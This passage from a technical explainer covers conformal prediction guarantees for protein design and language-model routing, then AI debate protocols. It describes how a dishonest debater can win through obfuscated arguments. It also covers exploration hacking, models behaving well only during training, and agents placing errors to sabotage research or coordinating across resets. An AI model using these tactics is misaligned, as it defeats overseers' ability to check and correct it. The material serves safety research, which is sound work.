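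They tested the method on a dataset with the brightness of all 8,192 combinations of two fluorescent proteins that differ at 13 positions. They trained on between 96 and 384 random combinations, then drew a design with probability proportional to exp(λ × predicted brightness), so a larger λ favours designs with higher predictions. Coverage for blue fluorescence stayed close to the 90% target and was at most 92.4%.

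However, the ranges were often too wide to use: at λ = 6 with 96 or 192 training proteins, many contained every brightness in the dataset. For red fluorescence, predicted brightness kept rising with λ, so an engineer looking only at the predictions would have seen no reason to stop increasing it. But above λ = 2, the lower end of the range exceeded the brightness of one of the parent proteins less often.

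With plenty of data, the developer can set some aside for calibration before training the model. The designs then don't depend on the calibration data, so the ordinary weights work again. Fannjiang and colleagues did this with proteins from the shell of a virus used in gene therapy, for which they had more than 8.5 million labelled sequences. Coverage was very close to 90% for every λ from 1 to 7, but at λ = 7 more than 17% of the designs had an infinite set.

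### Agents that choose many times

In *Conformal Validity Guarantees Exist for Any Data Distribution*, Prinster, Stanton and colleagues (2024) prove that suitable weights exist whenever the whole data sequence has a joint probability density. An example's weight is the probability that it came last, given the values of all the examples but not their order. This equals the density summed over all orderings that end with that example, divided by the density summed over all orderings. When the data are exchangeable, as in the garage example, all the weights are equal.

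This is impractical in general, because the developer would need to know the density of the entire sequence, and even 20 old examples plus a new one have about 5 × 10¹⁹ orderings. But if an agent chooses the inputs, most of the density cancels, because the chance of each outcome given its input is the same in every ordering. Only the probabilities of the agent choosing each input, given what it had seen, remain, and a developer who programmed the agent to choose at random knows them. After five choices from a starting sample of 32 examples, the exact calculation has about 52 million terms. Counting only the last two choices reduces this to about 1,300 but gives up the exact guarantee.

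The shortcut worked well in experiments. On fluorescent proteins, its coverage stayed above the target at all five design steps, while the coverage of ordinary conformal prediction and of the one-step method of Fannjiang and colleagues fell below it at some steps. With a neural network, versions that counted the last three or four choices met the target over ten steps, though some ranges were infinite. In active learning, which requests labels for the inputs with the most uncertain predictions, the three-choice version met the target for 70 steps. Prinster and colleagues found that limiting how strongly the agent could favour particular inputs kept the ranges finite without losing coverage.

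This method works poorly for an agent that always takes the task it rates highest. The agent would not have chosen most of the old examples in place of the new one, so those examples get zero weight and the range becomes infinite.

### Routers with a stated failure rate

Two routers from 2026 apply conformal methods to language models, with different guarantees. *RACER* (Hao, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) chooses a set of models for each query and combines their answers by voting. It limits the chance that the set contains no model with a correct answer. For example, with 99 calibration queries and a limit of 10%, it uses the smallest sets that fail on at most nine of those queries. If no model can answer a query, abstaining counts as correct. With seven candidate models, *RACER* raised accuracy by an average of 3.6 percentage points over routers that pick a single model.

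The limit applies on average across queries that are exchangeable with the calibration data, so a 10% limit allows a 50% failure rate on a topic that makes up a fifth of the queries. It also doesn't cover the final answer, because the other models can outvote a correct one.

In *Conformal LLM Routing with Distribution-Free Safety Guarantees*, Uddin and Bauer (2026) limit the failure rate among the queries that a router sends to the cheaper of two models. A failure is a query that the cheap model gets wrong and the expensive one would have got right. A simple classifier estimates from the query how safe it is to use the cheap model. The router uses the lowest threshold on this estimate at which a statistical upper bound on the failure rate is within the limit. The goal is for the true rate to exceed the limit at most 10% of the time over repeated calibration samples. This requires the failure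 rate to fall as the threshold rises, which it did at more than 99% of steps.

They tested the router with Mixtral-8x7B and GPT-4, both long out of date, and compared it with the usual practice of choosing the lowest threshold that meets the limit on a validation set:

| Questions and limit | Threshold | Sent to cheap model | Failure rate among these | Cost saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics, 30% | Conformal | 36.7% | 28.0% | 35% |
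| School mathematics, 30% | Usual practice | 59.6% | 31.7% | 58% |
| MMLU, 20% | Conformal | 90.3% | 19.1% | 87% |
| MMLU, 20% | Usual practice | 92.6% | 19.6% | 90% |

The comparison is weak evidence because it uses a single split of the data. The 31.7% comes from about 670 mathematics questions, so chance alone could account for the excess over 30%. Uddin and Bauer classify RACER as needing the models' outputs, but routers of the kind it builds on also score the models without calling them all. The more important difference is which queries the limit covers. Uddin and Bauer's router gives a relevant figure to a customer whose queries go to the cheap model, although they note that the failure rate on a particular topic may be higher.

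### The same questions with different settings

A guarantee can also fail when the questions stay the same but the provider changes how it runs the model. Doula and Mühlhäuser (2026) tested this with two common settings in *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift*. Temperature controls how strongly the model's probabilities concentrate on its most likely answers, and quantization stores the model's weights with fewer bits to save memory.

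Suppose a model gives three options probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%, and the conformal set includes every option above 25%. Halving the temperature squares the probabilities and rescales them to add up to 100%, which gives 78%, 20% and 2%. The second option drops out of the set, so the set misses the right answer if that option was correct.

Doula and Mühlhäuser tried 12 combinations of settings on eight small language models. The table shows average coverage at a low temperature with 4-bit quantization, against a target of 0.90:

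| Benchmark | Calibrated with the same settings | Calibrated with other settings, average | Calibrated with other settings, worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 0.902 | 0.639 | 0.508 |
| CommonsenseQA | 0.912 | 0.827 | 0.789 |
| DBpedia-14 | 0.901 | 0.863 | 0.827 |

Each setting caused failures even when the other stayed fixed, and the size of the drop varied widely between models. Reweighting for a shift in inputs wouldn't help, because the mix of questions is the same. A provider that knows its settings can recalibrate for them. If it doesn't know which settings will apply, it can calibrate for each combination and use the most cautious threshold. That threshold restored the target in nearly every case but gave larger sets.

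### The price of declining to answer

Many systems answer only when the model's confidence exceeds a threshold. Salem, Pontes and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models*, studied how to set this threshold so that at most 10% of the answers given are wrong. A single threshold for all questions looked adequate on average, but the error rate exceeded 10% in up to 47% of trials when they changed the mix of question groups. They had defined difficulty by the model's own confidence, which could have caused these failures, but the failures persisted when they used another model's scores.

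Their remedy is a separate threshold for each level of difficulty, with a correction for testing several groups at once. On school science questions with Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model, their averages imply roughly the following results per 1,000 questions:

| Policy | Answered | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always answer | 1,000 | 874 | 126 |
| One threshold | 849 | 790 | 59 |
| Thresholds by difficulty | 478 | 469 | 9 |

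The error rate never exceeded 10% in 500 trials with the separate thresholds, though these trials used the original mix of questions. The system gave about 50 fewer wrong answers and 320 fewer right ones than it did with one threshold. Only 1.8% of its answers were wrong, so it declined many questions it could have answered within the 10% limit. The correction for testing several groups accounts for over a quarter of the lost answers. With Gemma-3-4B, whose confidence scores are less informative, the share of questions answered fell from 29.4% to 8.4%.

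Setting a threshold for each group protects only the groups on the list. In *Beyond Perturbations* (2020), Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues let an opponent choose any test inputs. They assume that some rule in a known class labels every input correctly, and that the learner sees a batch of unlabelled test inputs before answering. The learner fits a rule to its labelled examples, then searches the class for a second rule that agrees with the first on those examples but disagrees on many of the test inputs. It declines to answer where the two disagree, and repeats the search until no such rule remains.

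The correct rule always agrees with the labelled examples. If the learner's rule were wrong on many of the inputs it had not yet declined, the search would therefore find the correct rule, or another like it, and the learner would decline more inputs. The learner declines few ordinary questions, because rules that agree on a large labelled sample seldom disagree on new questions from the same source. With n labelled examples and a class of VC dimension d, the error rate on the test batch and the share of ordinary questions declined are both about √(d/n), ignoring constants and logarithms. For d = 21 and n = 10,000, that is about 5%.

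The error rate is the number of wrong answers as a share of the whole batch, including declined inputs. If the learner declines 95% of a batch, every answer it gives could be wrong and the error rate would still be 5%. There is also no limit on how many of the opponent's inputs the learner may decline. The law firm would get answers to most of its usual questions, but if it sent only questions on Portuguese maritime law, which the labelled data don't contain, the learner might decline them all.

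## An opponent who chooses the question: probability estimates in AI debate

One proposal for training advanced AI systems depends on probability estimates that an opponent can attack. It is a form of *debate*, a method that Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed in 2018 for judging answers too complicated for a person to check. Two AI systems argue about an answer and narrow their dispute until it concerns something a person can judge. The person's verdict determines each system's training reward.

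*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2025) gives the example of a system that writes a large change to a program. Its opponent claims that one function returns a wrong value, and after a few exchanges the two disagree only about which version of a library the company runs. The judge can look that up without reading the program.

### Flaws that nobody can find

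A dishonest debater can exploit this narrowing. Suppose a number with hundreds of digits is the product of two secret primes, and the debater claims it is prime. Both sides can run the Miller–Rabin test, which quickly shows that the number isn't prime but doesn't reveal a factor. The dishonest debater divides the possible values of the smaller factor into 100 ranges and claims that none of them contains a factor.

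Exactly one of these 100 claims is false. The opponent would have to factor the number to find it, which nobody knows how to do efficiently, and faces the same problem each time the debater splits a range further. The opponent can only pick a range at random, and the claim about that range is true 99 times out of 100. The dishonest debater therefore usually wins, even though both sides know the argument has a flaw somewhere.

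Researchers call this the *obfuscated arguments problem*. According to Brown-Cohen and colleagues, it arose naturally in earlier experiments, so it isn't limited to number theory. An earlier protocol avoided it by making debaters write out the complete argument, but this loses the main advantage of debate, that nobody has to go through the whole argument.

### One round

In *prover-estimator debate*, the opponent no longer has to find the flaw. The prover, Alice, proposes an answer and defends it. The estimator, Bob, only assigns probabilities. Before the first round, Bob states a probability for the answer, and Alice earns a small reward if a random draw from that probability agrees with her. Each round then goes as follows:

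1. Alice says whether Bob's probability for the current claim is too low, too high or about right.
2. She splits the claim into q subclaims.
3. Bob gives each subclaim a probability, which may depend on the answers to earlier subclaims.
4. A trusted random draw turns these probabilities into yes-or-no answers, and a fixed rule combines the answers into a verdict on the current claim.
5. If Alice said "too low", she receives the verdict (1 or 0) minus Bob's earlier probability, multiplied by the round's stake. If she said "too high", the sign is reversed, and if she said "about right", she gets nothing. Bob's reward is always the negative of hers.
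6. Alice picks one subclaim, and the next round is about that.

In the last round, a person judges the claim directly. The stakes grow by a fixed factor from round to round.

In the prime-number example, Bob can give each of the 100 subclaims a probability of 99%. Alice can pick any range and say "too low", but she doesn't know where the factor is either. She gains 0.01 in 99 cases out of 100 and loses 0.99 in the other, so her average gain is zero.

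Bob's estimates must also be consistent with each other. He gave the claim "this number is prime" a probability of 0%, but if he treated the 100 subclaims as independent, they would all be true in 37% of draws, and Alice would profit from the inconsistency. Bob is therefore allowed to make his probabilities depend on earlier answers. He can say 99/100 for the first range, 98/99 for the second if the first is clear, and so on, so that every draw contains exactly one false subclaim.

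### Building an estimator out of the prover

Alice is a selector who sees Bob's probabilities before she chooses subclaims. Her average gain from finding errors is the average of (true answer − Bob's probability) over the subclaims she picks, with the sign flipped when she says "too high" instead of "too low". This is a multiaccuracy term with Alice's strategy in place of the group. Bob therefore only needs probabilities that Alice can't tell from the truth, in the sense of outcome indistinguishability, even if they aren't correct.

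Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that such a Bob exists for any fixed Alice. Their construction starts with a Bob who assigns equal probability to every combination of answers to the q subclaims. It then searches for a test, made from a few calls to Alice's strategy, whose average result differs by at least δ between the true answers and Bob's draws. If it finds one, it shifts Bob's probabilities to reduce the difference and searches again.

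The search has to end because each shift is a step of *gradient descent*, which repeatedly moves numbers in the direction that lowers a loss. By a standard theorem, Bob's average loss over T steps can exceed the loss of the true answers by at most about 1/√T. Each successful test means an excess of at least δ, so tests can succeed only about 1/δ² times, up to a factor that depends on q. The finished Bob consists of these corrections, each of which calls Alice, so the proof in effect uses Alice to build her own opponent.

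This closely resembles the loop that corrects a multicalibrated score, including the limit on the number of rounds. But here Alice supplies the tests, so nobody has to list groups in advance, and the number of corrections doesn't depend on how many strategies she could have used.

The other difference, which matters more in practice, is that the multicalibration loop measures errors against labelled answers, whereas this construction requires the true answer to every subclaim, including those that neither debater can work out. Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out that nobody can run the construction. It proves that a Bob of limited size exists, but a developer has to hope that ordinary training finds one.

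### What an honest prover needs

The rules must also reward Alice for telling the truth. Suppose her answer is right but Bob gives it only a 60% chance of being right. Let the initial reward be 1/8 and the stakes in the three rounds be 1/4, 1/2 and 1. Bob's low estimate saves him 1/8 × 0.4 = 0.05 at the start.

In the first round, Bob can give the subclaims accurate probabilities. These imply that the answer is certainly right, so he loses 1/4 × 0.4 = 0.10. Or he can underrate the subclaims so that they still imply 60%. If errors at most double from subclaims to claim, at least one subclaim must then be 20 points too low, and Alice picks that one. If Bob is accurate in the second round, he loses 1/2 × 0.2 = 0.10. If he keeps underrating, he is still 10 points off when the human judge rules, and he loses 0.10 then. Each of these losses is twice what he saved.

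This works because the stakes grow as fast as the errors can. The factor by which errors can grow, ρ, measures how *stable* Alice's argument is. Suppose a conclusion holds if at least three of five pieces of evidence are sound, and Bob underrates each piece by 10 points. Every draw that overturns the conclusion includes at least three unsound pieces, so the conclusion can be off by at most 5 × 10/3, or about 17 points, and ρ is 5/3. If the argument instead fails when any of five steps fails, the same 10-point errors can add up to 50 points, and ρ is 5.

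An earlier version of the paper defined stability incorrectly. It required the conclusion to change by less than ε/2 whenever Bob's probability for every subclaim was off by less than ε after every possible set of earlier answers. This left out estimators with correlated errors. For example, Bob could put a 10% chance on all five pieces of evidence being false together and 90% on all of them being true. His probability for each piece is then off by only 10 points overall, but so is his probability for the conclusion, so the error hasn't halved. Any argument that could come out either way has this problem, so ρ can't be below 1.

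The July 2026 version corrects the definition. The error in the conclusion must now be at most ρ times the largest error in any single subclaim's overall probability, no matter how Bob correlates his mistakes. The stakes then grow by a factor of ρ per round.

An unstable argument makes the honest reward very small. If the stakes grow in ten successive steps between the initial reward and the judge's verdict, an honest Alice can count on about 0.001 when ρ is 2, but only about 0.0000001 when ρ is 5. Bob has to keep his losses to a dishonest Alice well below that reward, or she would gain by lying. In the proof, his size grows with the inverse square of the loss he is allowed. For ρ = 2, five subclaims per round and a permitted loss of 1% of the honest reward, the bound is above 10¹⁷ operations, multiplied by the length of the question and ignoring constants. The paper describes Bob's effort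 as comparable to Alice's, and in complexity theory a polynomial factor counts as comparable. A developer would need a much smaller factor, though Bob may need far fewer operations than the bound allows.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues show that stable arguments exist when every human judgement rests on enough independent pieces of evidence, because Alice can then rely on a majority vote. The protocol can't check that the evidence is independent. If ten reports all repeat one mistaken source, the vote is stable but wrong. Stability otherwise affects only usefulness, because Bob can stop a dishonest Alice from winning even when arguments are unstable. But a developer who gets stability from voting needs the evidence to be independent for safety as well as usefulness.

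### An average over questions

Bob's side of the theorem limits what any prover can earn:

average reward ≤ (share of answers that are right) × (honest reward) + η

where η is the loss that Bob may concede. Alice therefore does best by being right almost always. If ε is the tolerance in the proof, the share of wrong answers at the end of successful training is below 5ε. Of this, 2ε allows for questions on which an honest Alice would have no suitable argument, ε for the remaining flaws in Bob's estimates, and 2ε for training that stops slightly short of the best strategies.

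The allowance for missing arguments is very small. Alice can lose as much as 1 in the last round but earns only about 0.001 for an honest debate, so one loss can cancel the reward from about 1,000 honest debates. The fraction of questions on which her argument is unstable, or on which she doesn't know the answers to her own subclaims, can therefore be only about ε times the honest reward, or roughly one in 100,000 for ε = 1%.

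Everything here is an average over the questions used in training. Brown-Cohen and colleagues also say that the judge won't always be able to tell which debater is right. Small selected fractions are a problem here too, because Alice can answer "about right" in most debates and claim an error only where she knows something. If she does this in 1% of debates, her average gain can stay below 0.001 while Bob is off by 10 points in those debates.

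The order of play also matters, because the proof fixes Alice's strategy and then builds a Bob to match it. A Bob who does well against the current Alice may have weaknesses that a retrained Alice can find. He is in a weaker position than the online forecasters, who can withstand an adversary that adapts every round, but they see every outcome. Brown-Cohen and colleagues recommend updating Bob several times for each update to Alice. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026), an October follow-up, presents a new protocol with worst-case guarantees, in which honesty is a *dominant strategy*, the best choice whatever the opponent does.

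Alice also influences which question reaches the human judge. If people are reliably wrong about some kind of question, she can steer debates toward those questions, and an honest Bob will lose. The UK AI Security Institute lists this as an open problem. It asks for a protocol that stops the prover from consulting people on such questions, even when nobody knows in advance which questions they are.

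### Will training find these strategies?

The theorem describes a state in which neither system can gain much by changing its strategy, but training may not reach that state. One worry is *exploration hacking*, in which a model avoids trying certain strategies so that training won't reinforce them. For example, a model might never use a strong counterargument, to keep people from learning about it. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) calls the lack of a reliable defence against this a major gap.

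In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained a prover and an estimator with reinforcement learning. The debates were about reading-comprehension questions on long passages, and larger language models stood in for the human judge. The estimator was trained directly on that judge's verdicts with a squared-error loss. Its accuracy stayed around 60% with no clear upward trend. In a sample debate, its estimates were close to 50% at every level, although it could read the passage. The prover's subclaims often had little to do with the claim they were supposed to support.

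Guan and Hou see a structural mismatch between the incentives in the theory and what gradient-based training learns, and they deny that scale alone explains the failure. Their experiment can't show whether they are right. Most runs used a model with 1 billion parameters, and the largest model, with 8 billion, trained for only 120 iterations. The prover barely changed during training, so the experiment stayed far from the situation the theorem describes. The debates were also shallow and included no deliberately obfuscated arguments. The results do show that small models have difficulty estimating probabilities for freely worded subclaims, even when they are trained on correct answers.

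### Keeping the error rate down in use

Suppose training succeeds and the system is wrong on at most a share ε of the training questions. For users whose questions make up only a fraction γ of those, the limit on the error rate is again ε/γ. A system might also behave well only during training.

Buhl and colleagues propose to keep training the system while it is in use. Debates would evaluate every answer and action, and the developer would regularly retrain on the results. If one decision can do at most one unit of harm and the developer retrains after every k decisions, the total harm over T decisions, compared with a perfectly aligned system, is at most about

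k√T + εT

ignoring constants. With k = 10 and ε = 1%, each term is 10,000 after a million decisions. After 100 million, the first is 100,000 and the second is a million. Retraining more often shrinks only the first term, so the guarantee never gets below an average of 1% per decision.

Buhl and colleagues therefore limit their argument to settings where a few errors can't do much damage. Their example is an AI agent that does research in a data centre with no outside connection. The agent works for a fixed period, such as 12 hours, and hands over a paper. The company then resets the data centre, and uses the paper only if it passes several separate debates.

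If the agent takes 10,000 actions per period with an error rate of 0.1%, about ten will be bad. Because a capable system might control where its errors fall, Buhl and colleagues assume each error does as much harm as possible. Ten bad actions may be tolerable if it takes 50 to sabotage the research, but not if one is enough. The calculation fails if copies of the agent coordinate across resets. Buhl and colleagues don't think current techniques can support a strong safety argument of this kind.

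The UK AI Security Institute lists as an open question whether developers can maintain an error rate of ε once a system is in use. It also asks whether they could restrict what the system can do in the remaining cases, or apply online training methods to candidate actions before the system carries one out. Its agenda also suggests averaging over many outputs, so that no single response is decisive. That would help if errors occurred at random. But if a system is wrong on 1% of questions and gives the same wrong answer to them every time, averaging 100 of its responses leaves the error rate at 1%.
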